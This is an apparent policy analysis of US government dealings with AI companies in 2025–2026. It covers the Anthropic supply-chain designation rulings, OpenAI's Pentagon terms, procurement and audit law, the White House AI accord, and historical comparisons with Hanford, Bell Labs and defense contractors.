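The same constitutional protection for speech applied in both cases, so the difference in wording cannot explain why the courts disagreed about motive. They may have disagreed partly because Lin was also judging the social media posts and the ban on commercial dealings, which were plainly hostile. The appeals court was reviewing a narrower decision to exclude a supplier. The courts also described what seems to be the same incident differently. According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit relied on evidence that Anthropic had claimed a possible operation would break its terms of use. Lin found only that an unnamed executive had questioned a use of Claude in a conversation with a software vendor, that nobody had acted on it, and that Amodei had then told the Pentagon he had no objection.

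Lin's account of the motive is more convincing, because it fits the government's own words and its continued negotiations after the designation. The appeals court's narrower point is harder to dismiss, because a military user may reasonably worry about a model that refuses to work, whatever its maker intended. But that worry more clearly justifies leaving the model out of certain systems than immediate exclusion from the Pentagon's entire supply chain.

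Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, Foretek (2026) reported. The request was still pending in November. Full appeals courts seldom agree to rehear a case, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances.

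It was also unclear how widely the designation applied. To apply the ban broadly, the Pentagon needs to post a formal exclusion order in the federal contractor database, and Steptoe points out that it had not done so by mid-October. Contractors whose agreements include the relevant clauses may have to report where they use Claude in government work and stop if told to. Whether a contractor's accounting department may keep using Claude for unrelated work depends on the case.

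### OpenAI's terms

Hours after the break with Anthropic on 27 February, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The company said it too opposed using its models for mass domestic surveillance and for directing autonomous weapons. But it accepted use for all lawful purposes and relied on practical safeguards. The models would run only in the cloud, OpenAI would operate its own safety systems around them, and staff with security clearances would stay involved.

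A model deployed only in the cloud is poorly suited to steering a drone without supervision, because a drone that may lose its radio link needs software on board. The model could still help choose the drone's targets before take-off, so the safeguard of cloud-only deployment does not exclude AI from decisions to kill.

OpenAI's terms gave the Pentagon the legal wording it wanted, but on paper they leave the company with more technical influence than Anthropic had. Anthropic's contract banned certain uses, but the company could not see what military users were doing. A company that runs the safety systems could, depending on their design, detect or block a forbidden request. If the Pentagon mainly feared that a supplier might interrupt a mission, OpenAI's arrangement would seem at least as worrying. This suggests the dispute was as much about who has formal authority as about what the software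 can do.

How much OpenAI's safeguards achieve depends on details that remain secret, including the redacted oversight section of the February agreement. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei called them "safety theater". As a competitor who had just lost the business, he had reason to criticize them, but outsiders cannot check whether he was right.

### Other ways to put pressure on a company

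If the Pentagon objects to a company's restrictions on how its model may be used, the simplest response is to buy from another company. The government also has powers to compel a company or limit its other business, though each power has its own legal constraints.

The Defense Production Act of 1950, passed during the Korean War, lets the President require companies to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before other customers' orders. It works best when a factory already makes the product. If the Army needs a thousand pumps and a manufacturer has promised them to a shipping company, the government can require the manufacturer to supply the Army first.

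Hegseth's threat went further, because the Pentagon wanted Claude on terms that Anthropic did not offer. The regulations generally let a supplier reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a customer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its use restrictions were part of its regular terms. The government could have replied that Claude Gov already existed, so removing a clause required no new product. That reply would be weaker if the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain the model to stop refusing certain tasks, since the company would have to make something it had never sold. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court has ruled on these arguments.

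Even in an emergency, the President needs authority from Congress or the Constitution. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither source had given him that power. An order under the Defense Production Act would have a stronger legal basis than Truman's seizure, but only if the act allowed it.

In June 2026 the government placed export controls on two Anthropic models. The legal basis for such controls is normally the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or, in some cases, shares it with foreigners in the United States. Export controls do not entitle the Pentagon to use a model or cancel a restriction in a contract, but they can make a company lose foreign customers and so depend more on government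 business.

These controls are also harder to challenge in court. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from most of the ordinary law on reviewing agency decisions. That law provided several of the grounds on which Anthropic won in California. A company can still argue that a control violates the Constitution, for instance because officials imposed it to punish speech.

### Influence after delivery

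DuPont had no say in the use of the plutonium it delivered at Hanford, but an AI company can influence how a customer uses its model long after the first delivery. How much influence it has depends on the arrangement.

Some of that influence comes from training, before the military receives the model. The company chooses the examples and instructions used in training, and these affect which requests the model will refuse. An aircraft has limits on speed and range, but none that depend on the mission's purpose. Deleting a use restriction from the contract leaves the trained refusals in place. To change them, the Pentagon needs the company's help, or the rights and skill to retrain the model itself.

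A company can gain more direct control by running the model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse, block requests or end the service. Anthropic lacked this control over Claude Gov and could not see the prompts, because the Pentagon and its contractors ran the model.

The company also controls the development of later models. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it as a software firm might fix an accounting program. It has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to replace the old one. The Pentagon can therefore reject an update it dislikes, but it then keeps a model that newer ones soon outperform. The F-35 also depends on its maker for new software, but an AI model falls behind much faster, and its replacement may differ in what it refuses as well as in what it can do.

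Events after the designation showed how strong this attraction is. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would make a new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity. Within weeks, White House officials were discussing ways to work with the company, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California saw this as evidence that the government did not really consider Anthropic a saboteur. The D.C. Circuit thought the cooperation was too limited to matter.

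Under the appeals court's broad reading of "manipulate", an AI company's ordinary ability to change its model could become a ground for excluding it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over an unpaid bill would also be a supply chain risk. The court required reasonable grounds for concern, so the ability to change a product may not be enough alone. But OpenAI, Google and SpaceX also train the models they supply and decide when to replace them, so the Pentagon could use much the same argument against any of them in a future dispute over terms.

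## Who can hold the companies and the agencies to account?

Anthropic's lawsuits made the Pentagon explain its actions to judges, but only because the company had lost business and chose to sue. When the Pentagon and a company agree, someone else has to question the arrangement. During the war, hardly anyone outside the executive branch knew enough about Hanford to do that. The military's use of AI is public knowledge today, but outsiders struggle to learn the terms, cost and results.

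### Congress and the power to refuse money

Congress can hold hearings, demand documents, change the law and withhold money, but first it has to know what an agency is doing. The Pentagon has to tell Congress in advance only about prototype agreements above $500 million. For those between $100 million and $500 million, federal law only requires the head of the contracting office to certify in writing that the project qualifies and that this type of agreement is essential to its success. The four AI agreements of 2025 fell in that range, so the Pentagon did not have to tell Congress beforehand. It must notify congressional committees of follow-on production above $100 million, but it does not have to do so in advance.

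The Pentagon also sends Congress a yearly report on its prototype agreements, covering who took part, what it paid and how the projects are going. According to the GAO, officials compile the report by asking offices across the department for their figures. The department obligated more than $16 billion for prototypes in fiscal 2024 but does not know how many led to production under ordinary contracts, so it can give a congressional committee only part of an answer on whether they were worth the money.

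Individual members of Congress have less power than committees. Senator Warren could ask for the text of the eight classified-network agreements, but she could not issue a subpoena on her own. Some of the agreements may not have had a final text when the Pentagon announced them. A Pentagon official told the Miami Herald that some companies had active contracts, while others had made agreements and would sign formal contracts later. The department did not disclose how much it would pay each company.

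Donated computing raises a different problem, because Congress's strongest power is to refuse money. Under the Constitution, agencies can spend Treasury funds only as Congress has appropriated them. Officials must generally pass any money they receive for the government to the Treasury, and an agency may not supplement its budget with gifts unless a law allows it. The Antideficiency Act, which bars agencies from spending more than Congress has provided, also forbids them to accept voluntary services except in emergencies. The GAO reads that ban narrowly because it was meant to stop people from working unasked and then demanding payment. An agency can usually accept free services if the donor agrees in writing beforehand not to seek payment.

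Congress has also made exceptions that help the Genesis Mission. The Energy Secretary may accept gifts of property that assist the department's work, and federal laboratories may accept services and equipment from their partners under cooperative research agreements. Computing credits fit the second exception better because a credit is a claim on a service, so the pledges are probably lawful if the department accepts them through a cooperative research agreement.

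Donations from companies can weaken Congress in practice. Suppose a laboratory asks for $30 million of computing for a project that a committee dislikes, and the committee removes the money. If a company then donates the computing, the project goes ahead. Congress can refuse money by doing nothing, but to stop the donated project it would have to pass a ban, which needs a majority in both chambers and usually the President's signature.

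So far the effect looks limited. Laboratories cannot use credits to pay salaries or maintain buildings, and the director of the Genesis Mission complained of a lack of money even after the companies pledged $2.4 billion. The greater risk may come later, when the credits run out and laboratories ask Congress to pay for tools they already depend on.

### What government auditors may examine

Other transaction agreements are exempt from many of the rules that help auditors follow a contractor's costs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*, the exemption covers the laws on truthful cost data, competition and inventions, as well as the cost accounting standards and the Contract Disputes Act, which governs claims between agencies and contractors. The watchdog group POGO says it also covers the rules that usually give auditing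 agencies access to contractors' records. The Pentagon gets such access automatically under most large weapons contracts, but has to negotiate for it under these agreements. The Antideficiency Act, the protection of trade secrets, procurement ethics rules and parts of the Freedom of Information Act still apply.

A prototype agreement that provides for total payments of more than $5 million must normally include a clause that lets the GAO examine the records of any company taking part. An agreement with a $200 million ceiling seems to meet that threshold, even if the Pentagon has obligated only $2 million. But the GAO's access also depends on what other agreements the company had with the government in the previous year.

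| The company's government agreements in the previous year | What the clause must let the GAO examine |
|---|---|
| None that allowed a government audit | Nothing, because the requirement does not apply |
| Only other transactions or cooperative agreements, at least one of which allowed an audit | Only the kinds of records that the earlier agreements opened to audit |
| At least one ordinary contract that allowed an audit | Any of the company's records |

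A company can claim the first exemption repeatedly if it signs only other transaction agreements without audit rights, because a year later it still has no agreement that allows audits. Whether OpenAI qualified in June 2025 depends on what other federal agreements it had signed in the year before. The rule makes it easier for new companies to work with the Pentagon, but it applies to companies of any size.

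The head of the contracting office can also waive the clause in the public interest, after notifying Congress and the GAO and giving the reasons. The GAO's right ends three years after the final payment. Congress had not changed these provisions by September 2026, according to the current U.S. Code.

When the GAO cannot examine a company's records, it can still request the Pentagon's records under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, which gives it a general right to agency records. This helps only if the Pentagon has the information. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the department always does, because companies treat many military AI systems as proprietary. It also reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its central efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians. An auditor can check how an agency used its test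 results, but can't easily work out what a test would have shown if it was never run.

### Why courts see so few cases

Courts can order officials to produce documents and cancel unlawful decisions. That is why the fullest public account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic comes from a judge. But a court can act only when someone with a legal right to sue brings a case, and a company that accepts the Pentagon's terms has no reason to challenge them.

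Complaints about federal purchasing usually come from losing competitors. A company that loses an ordinary contract can protest to the GAO, which must decide within 100 days. The GAO does not hear protests against the award of other transaction agreements, but it will consider whether an agency was entitled to use one. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that lawyers disagreed about how much power the Court of Federal Claims has to hear such protests.

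People affected by the use of a model have an even harder time holding anyone to account. Someone who suspects that an agency used AI to build a profile of them usually can't prove it, because the agency keeps its methods secret. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications or was about to. Suits against the companies over their civilian products face fewer obstacles of this kind, but they reveal little about what the government does with a model.

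### The records case and the disputed OpenAI document

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request federal records, even if no company or committee takes an interest. But The Intercept had to sue to get the 2025 agreements, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and received them with large parts blacked out. One of the government's reasons for the redactions was corporate confidentiality, which protects a company's business interests, even though the documents are government contracts.

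The law also protects companies from disclosure. Under the U.S. Code (2014), for five years after the Pentagon received certain information through other transaction agreements, nobody could compel it to release that information. Spending under these agreements is hard to follow. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that they do not appear on USASpending, the government's main public spending site. In early 2026 the government began moving the procurement database that did list them to a site that requires an account. A $3.5 million payment from U.S. Cyber Command to OpenAI drew almost no attention, although it was larger than the sum obligated under the well-known $200 million agreement.

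The most disputed page in the release called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the page comes from a draft and that the company rejected the wording. But The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents and explicitly excluded drafts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the page was part of the signed contract, and withdrew that answer only after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

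Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the Pentagon's research chief, suggested that officials had released a draft by mistake. He promised to explain how that had happened, then stopped answering questions. The Justice Department's lawyer later said the correct document would follow, but gave no date.

This account is plausible. Two drafts can have the same version number, and an office that releases hundreds of pages can include the wrong one. The paper OpenAI signed on 6 February shows that the company accepted a version numbered P00003, but not which text that version contained. But the Pentagon's records staff, its lawyer and the officials who cleared the release would all have had to miss the error. The Intercept discloses that it has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024. That is a reason to read its interpretation with care, though the lawsuit doesn't affect what the government's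 lawyer said.

OpenAI says it never agreed to such language, but the Pentagon says only that the phrase is in no "active" contract. That would be true even if an earlier version had contained the phrase until the parties signed a new one on 27 February. Publishing the signed text of 6 February would settle the question.

The case shows that the public may not know which terms are binding. Either the government's own lawyer believed for some hours that the wrong text was the contract, or the lawyer was right at first and then retracted a correct answer. Outsiders cannot tell which, and must rely on what the two parties say about their agreement. They also cannot check OpenAI's statement that its contract prohibits mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". The Intercept reads the deal as allowing whatever the government considers legal.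 Both accounts could be partly right if the contract lists the prohibitions but defines them by existing law.

Even a complete contract would show only what the military is allowed to do. The Intercept reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Anthropic could not answer for any such use because it could not see it, and only the military has the records.

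### The White House accord and private auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. It is one page long and voluntary. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company undertakes to:

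- monitor its models during training and use, especially for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from hacking other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an "independent external auditor or evaluator" check them too;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

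Companies now test their own models and publish what they choose, so an outside auditor could be an improvement. But the accord has the auditor assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. If a company checks its models' activity once a week, an auditor could confirm that the weekly check works without asking whether a model could do serious damage between checks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a common way of testing. The companies are to develop standards together.

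Two months later, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist.

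By Bovens's test of accountability, the board committee is the forum. It can question managers and demand changes, but it belongs to the company, and the accord does not require it to publish anything or report to the government. The review of a federally funded research center is also partly internal, but the sponsor that conducts it can end the center's funding. A company that ignores its auditor breaks its promise under the accord but does not break the law. If the company told the public it was complying, the Federal Trade Commission might treat the statement as deceptive, but the commission would first have to find out.

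*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, compares the accord with the voluntary commitments President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. It also describes stronger rules: Illinois has made safety audits compulsory, California is setting up a process to validate AI auditors, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include independent evaluation. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

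The accord also doesn't cover the government's conduct. Its auditors examine whether a company controls its models, but not how the Pentagon uses them. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. One of its four leaders is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the risk assessment against the company. He knows the subject well, but he would be reporting on risks that his department helps create.

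Other safety arrangements are less open than the accord. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". Publishing defenses can help attackers get around them, which is a reason to keep the details from the public, but not from the congressional committees that receive classified briefings. If those committees cannot examine the measures, the companies and the White House are judging their own work.

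### Do competition and customers do the same job?

Defenders of the present arrangement can argue that the rules for weapons makers substituted for a market. The Pentagon audits Lockheed Martin's costs because no other company sells F-35s. AI companies have competitors, so a buyer can compare prices. Millions of civilian users also find faults in AI models and complain about them publicly, and fighter aircraft get no such testing before a war. Investors have a reason to prevent scandals that would drive those users away.

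Civilian customers also make it easier for a company to resist the government. Poulson cites an investor who told the Financial Times that Anthropic's projected yearly revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in early March 2026. The company was losing its dispute with the Pentagon at the time. The growth shows that Anthropic could survive losing its military business, but not that customers approved of its position, because demand for AI was rising anyway.

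The argument is fairly convincing on price, at least for products the Pentagon buys in their ordinary commercial form, but less so when the military version differs from the civilian one. If a company trains a model for the military to refuse fewer requests, ordinary users never see how that model behaves. Military spending can also be large but hard to compare. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted more than $5.8 billion that the Pentagon had earmarked in one fiscal year for work by nine AI firms, and an expert told it that other transaction agreements were perfect for "sweetheart deals".

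Market pressure also comes from customers, and the people most at risk from surveillance or a mistaken airstrike may not be customers. Someone whose location data an agency has bought probably doesn't know which model the agency used, and so can't punish the model's developer by cancelling a subscription. Employees know more and can threaten to leave, but secrecy limits them too. In the spring of 2026, hundreds of Google employees urged their chief executive to refuse classified work, arguing that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge, but Google still made its agreement with the Pentagon.

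Competition can even discourage caution. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its main competitors soon agreed to supply the classified networks. Sam Altman later called OpenAI's deal "definitely rushed". If the companies instead agreed on limits that none would drop, they might break antitrust law. Private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development, and Crowell & Moring warns that the regular meetings planned under the accord could raise similar concerns.

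## Which of the older models fits best?

None of the four older models fits present practice as a whole. The AI companies most resemble Bell Labs, because they choose their own research and get most of their money from civilian sources. Their sales to the Pentagon are more like defense contracting. The table's entries for the older models describe the usual case.

| Measure | DuPont at Hanford | Research centers (FFRDCs) | Bell Labs | Defense contractors | AI companies since 2025 |
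|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the assets? | The government | The government at most Energy Department laboratories; elsewhere it varies | AT&T | The company owns its business; the military owns the finished weapons | The companies own their models and own or rent the machines |
| Who pays, and who bears the losses? | The government, for both | The sponsor pays; taxpayers bear most losses | Telephone subscribers, if regulators approved the cost | The government pays; the company shares overruns under many contracts | Investors, lenders and civilian customers; agencies pay small agreed sums |
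| Who sets the goals? | The Army | The sponsor | AT&T | The military | The companies for general models; agencies for military versions and Genesis research |
| Who decides on use? | The government | The sponsor | AT&T, within regulatory limits | The military | The agency, within the law and any limits the company has kept |
| Who holds the inventions? | The government | Often the operator, with a licence for the government | AT&T, with compulsory licensing from 1956 | It depends on who paid | Mostly the companies; other rights are negotiated and seldom published |
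| How can either side leave? | DuPont left and the plant kept running | The sponsor can replace the operator | Only through years of litigation | The government can cancel, but often has no other maker | Both can leave, at some cost in disruption |
| Who inspects? | The Army, in secret | The sponsor and government auditors | Regulators, using AT&T's figures | Pentagon auditors and inspectors, and the GAO | Agencies, on mostly secret terms, and auditors the companies hire |

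### Row by row

In ownership, the AI companies are much closer to AT&T than to DuPont, but AT&T owned its exchanges and cables, while an AI company often rents its machines. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, the company's cloud computing commitments over the next seven to ten years come to about $114.5 billion for Google, at least $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. A government that wanted to own AI as the Army owned Hanford would have to take the weights from one company and many of the chips from others.

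No older model matches the way AI companies pay for their work. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, on revenue of $4.59 billion. DuPont would have passed such a loss to the Army, and AT&T could have asked its regulators for higher prices. Anthropic's investors bore the company's loss and have since provided a large reserve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, counts $141 billion that Anthropic has raised and $131 billion that it still has on hand.

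Bell Labs is again the best fit in the goals row. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust with no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the directors, and the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on other shareholder matters. The law requires the company to balance its investors' interests against a stated public purpose, but its own directors decide how. No outside body has the power over Anthropic's prices that the telephone commissions had over AT&T's.

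The Pentagon wants to use AI models as freely as it uses an F-35, and the agreements of May 2026 come close to allowing that. But the companies say they still prohibit some uses, which Lockheed Martin does not do for its aircraft. OpenAI said in July that its contracts with the department still ruled out three uses, including directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

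AI companies' rights in inventions are closest to those of weapons makers, but an AI company under an other transaction agreement has to negotiate for rights that a weapons maker gets by law if it paid for its own development.

The government can switch suppliers more easily than in most of the older models. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, less than four months after its break with the company. It could not have replaced two-thirds of its fighter aircraft in that time. However, the figure comes from the Pentagon, which was in court with Anthropic when it came out. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote in October that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement.

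The government inspects AI companies less closely than it inspects weapons makers or the research centers. The telephone commissions relied on AT&T's figures, but they could at least demand them. Some of the best public evidence on how much AI companies sell to the government comes from documents that Anthropic and SpaceX had to file before selling shares.

### How much do the companies depend on the government?

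OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualized revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. Annualized revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Compared with that figure, the Pentagon agreement of June 2025 was very small:

- Ceiling: $200 million ÷ $20 billion = 1 percent
- First obligation: $2 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.01 percent

Both results are upper limits, because revenue was above $20 billion. They also depend on the revenue figure and the length of the agreement. Dubach puts OpenAI's actual 2025 revenue at $13.1 billion, which would make the agreement's ceiling 1.5 percent of revenue. The agreement was meant to last about a year, a shorter term than many large Pentagon technology contracts have (Breaking Defense, 2025), but it now runs for two. Spread over two years, the ceiling is $100 million a year, or half a percent of the annualized revenue figure.

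The known later awards hardly change the result. HigherGov (2025) records $3.5 million from U.S. Cyber Command for training on an AI platform, which brings the two obligations to about $5.5 million, or less than 0.03 percent. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA 2025) announced that civilian and military agencies could get ChatGPT Enterprise for one dollar per agency. In September 2026 GSA announced discounted access with usage-based pricing. That could become a real source of income, but its size is not yet known.

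The table sets these figures beside those of other companies.

| Company | Government business | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, full ceiling | $200 million | More than $20 billion, annualized | At most 1 percent |
| OpenAI, two known obligations | $5.5 million | More than $20 billion, annualized | Less than 0.03 percent |
| Anthropic | Not stated | $4.59 billion in 2025 | Less than 1 percent |
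| SpaceX, including xAI | About $3.7 billion | $18.7 billion in 2025 | About 20 percent |
| Lockheed Martin, US government only | About $52 billion | $71 billion in 2024 | 73 percent |

Anthropic's share comes from its prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Dubach had estimated 2 percent for Anthropic and 5 percent for OpenAI. The prospectus is a better source because investors can sue over false statements in it. OpenAI's figure remains uncertain because it may omit classified work, sales through cloud providers and the agreement for classified networks.

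Even generous assumptions leave a wide gap in dependence on government revenue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted $5.8 billion for nine AI firms. Divided equally, that would be about $640 million each, or 3 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue. Dubach treats the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request of $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems as a sign that the companies will come to depend on the Pentagon. If OpenAI had received the entire $13.4 billion on top of $20 billion from other customers, the Pentagon would have provided about 40 percent of its revenue, roughly Boeing's level of dependence. Anthropic had $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, more than the Pentagon's entire request.

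SpaceX is the exception. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) reports that a fifth of the company's revenue came from US agencies, mostly for work that has little to do with AI. In 2025 SpaceX launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the military's main launch programme and all five American cargo and crew flights to the International Space Station. The company warned in its prospectus that worse relations with federal agencies could seriously harm its business. The Pentagon therefore has more power over SpaceX, the developer of xAI's Grok model, than over OpenAI, but it also has more to lose from a dispute.

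### What this does to bargaining power

A customer that provides 1 percent of revenue cannot get much by threatening to leave. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so it took in $200 million, the ceiling on its Pentagon agreement, in little more than a day. Small sales also make it hard for the Pentagon to insist on cost audits or ownership of model weights, because the company can decline the work. The company still has a reason to want the work, since a first agreement can lead to larger ones. OpenAI has hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, to advise on how the military and its allies can use AI, according to Business Standard's *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role*.

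The government's other powers affect these companies far more than its purchases do. Federal contracts were worth less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue. But after the government placed export controls on two of the company's models in June, Mint reports, Anthropic switched them off for all customers to be sure of complying, until the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions. The supply chain designation similarly threatened business worth far more than the Pentagon's own purchases.

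Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one company refuses a contract term, but much less if all of them refuse it. The Pentagon would then have no finished model of comparable quality to use instead.

### The case for each older model

Dubach makes the strongest argument for comparing AI companies to defense contractors. Classified work requires cleared staff, separate buildings and special procedures. He puts the average wait for a security clearance at 243 days, so rivals cannot quickly catch up with a company that already has a cleared workforce. The Pentagon documents of 2025 and 2026 also show close cooperation. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies military AI, told The Intercept that company engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department.

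Dubach expects military money to pull AI companies steadily towards the government, as it did Lockheed, and offers the data company Palantir as the model. But his own figures show Palantir's dependence falling. Government customers provided 58.2 percent of its revenue in 2021 and 53.7 percent in 2025, because its commercial sales grew faster. He also calls the cost of replacing a supplier on classified systems close to prohibitive, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's claim to have moved about two-thirds of its work off Claude within months. The remaining third may well be the hardest to move, and Toh and Mullins cite reports of trouble removing Claude from systems that missions rely on. Lock-in is therefore a problem for some systems, but it hasn't made the AI companies financially dependent on the military.

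Bell Labs is the best match for the AI companies' research. Civilian customers fund that research, its results matter to national security, and the government cannot direct it. But the comparison fails on the two features that made the Bell System tolerable to the public. AT&T was a monopoly whose prices regulators supervised, whereas AI companies compete and set their own. AT&T also had to share its inventions, while AI companies have become more secretive. Dubach notes that OpenAI published the code of its first GPT model in 2018 but did not disclose the design of GPT-4 in 2023. He adds that nothing like the 1956 decree could force companies doing classified work to license their technology. This claim is probably too strong, because an antitrust court could still order a company to license its civilian patents.

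AI companies most resemble federally funded research centers in the advice they give. They advise the Pentagon on strategy and see some of its plans, much as RAND or MITRE might, but they have not given up selling products in return. Ramo-Wooldridge was in much the same position when it advised on missiles while its owner hoped to sell hardware. The Pentagon therefore gets some of the benefits of a research center without the ban on selling products that makes a center's advice trustworthy.

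DuPont's wartime work for the Army resembles AI development in its urgency, foreign rival and shortage of skilled people, but the terms were different. The Army had to persuade DuPont to begin, and DuPont wanted to leave when the war ended. The AI companies began years before the government asked, and they are betting their future on staying in the field.

The dollar that agencies paid for ChatGPT only superficially resembles the dollar paid to DuPont. The government paid DuPont its dollar on top of repaying all its costs, while OpenAI received only the dollar and had to cover the cost of the service itself. OpenAI presumably hoped to gain paying customers later, and within about a year the GSA was announcing prices based on use.

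### Judging the three arrangements separately

The Pentagon agreements fit the defense contractor model in that the military defines the task, pays for a prototype and decides whether to accept it. But the model predicts the suppliers' behaviour badly. A company in Lockheed Martin's position would have had to accept "any lawful use" or shrink, while Anthropic refused and kept growing. The Bell Labs model is no better at predicting the Pentagon's behaviour. The Pentagon protected AT&T from the Justice Department in the 1950s because it had no substitute, but in 2026 it had substitutes and attacked its supplier itself. The AI companies are closest to large commercial suppliers that have taken on some military work, and none of the four older models covers that case.

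Of the three arrangements, the Genesis Mission fits an older model best, because most of it takes place inside one. Nearly all of its laboratories are federally funded research centers, but the companies that lend them computing and AI models are not. These companies are a new kind of donor, and the older model does not cover what they may expect in return.

Stargate does not fit any of the four. It resembles the Bell System only in that private owners are building a costly network, mainly for civilian customers. AT&T could expect to recover reasonable costs through regulated prices, but Stargate's owners and lenders have no such assurance. Its contracts are those of a private building programme, though speeches about it may recall the Manhattan Project. A federal loan guarantee would change that judgement, because taxpayers would then share any losses without owning the plant.

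### Soft nationalization

Some writers on AI policy expect "soft nationalization", in which the government gradually gains control through many separate powers while the companies stay in private hands, rather than either private control or a new Manhattan Project. These powers include contracts, reporting duties, security clearances, export controls, limits on computing, government seats on company boards and, at the extreme, a full takeover. They argue that officials will feel growing pressure over national security but will find outright nationalization legally difficult, very expensive and likely to slow the companies down. So they expect officials to use as many of the lesser powers as a situation seems to require.

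Events in 2026 give this reading some support. Within a few months the government threatened to use the Defense Production Act, designated a supplier a security risk, restricted the export of two models and reached a voluntary agreement with six companies. None of these actions required the government to buy a share in an AI company, and some of them affected the companies more than any contract did.

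Soft nationalization is weaker as a prediction that government control will steadily grow. The Commerce Department lifted its export restrictions, a judge overturned one of the two designations against Anthropic, and the government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Departments also took conflicting approaches, as the Energy Department accepted Anthropic's help while the Pentagon tried to exclude the company. The term is also too broad. Banks, airlines and drug makers have inspectors, licences and federal contracts, and few people would call them softly nationalized. If every rule counts as a step towards nationalization, hardly any evidence could prove the idea wrong.

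A fairer test of soft nationalization is whether the government's powers last and reach the companies' main decisions. Requiring federal approval before a company trains or releases a model would be strong evidence of it, as would giving officials votes on company boards. If the powers keep expiring, or courts keep striking them down, ordinary regulation and political pressure are better descriptions.

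### Privatization

Toh and Mullins see the opposite trend. During the Second World War, federal planners allocated scarce materials and set prices and wages. From the late 1970s, the government increasingly bought technology from companies and let its own ability to build weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases decline. They see AI as the latest and perhaps most serious stage of the government's long retreat, because the military mostly rents systems that now influence which targets it strikes.

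Their best example is the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines sensor data, commercial data and AI tools to help plan operations, including strikes. It grew out of a Pentagon project that Google left in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Taxpayers paid for the platform's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies. Dubach reports that Palantir's Maven contract grew from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

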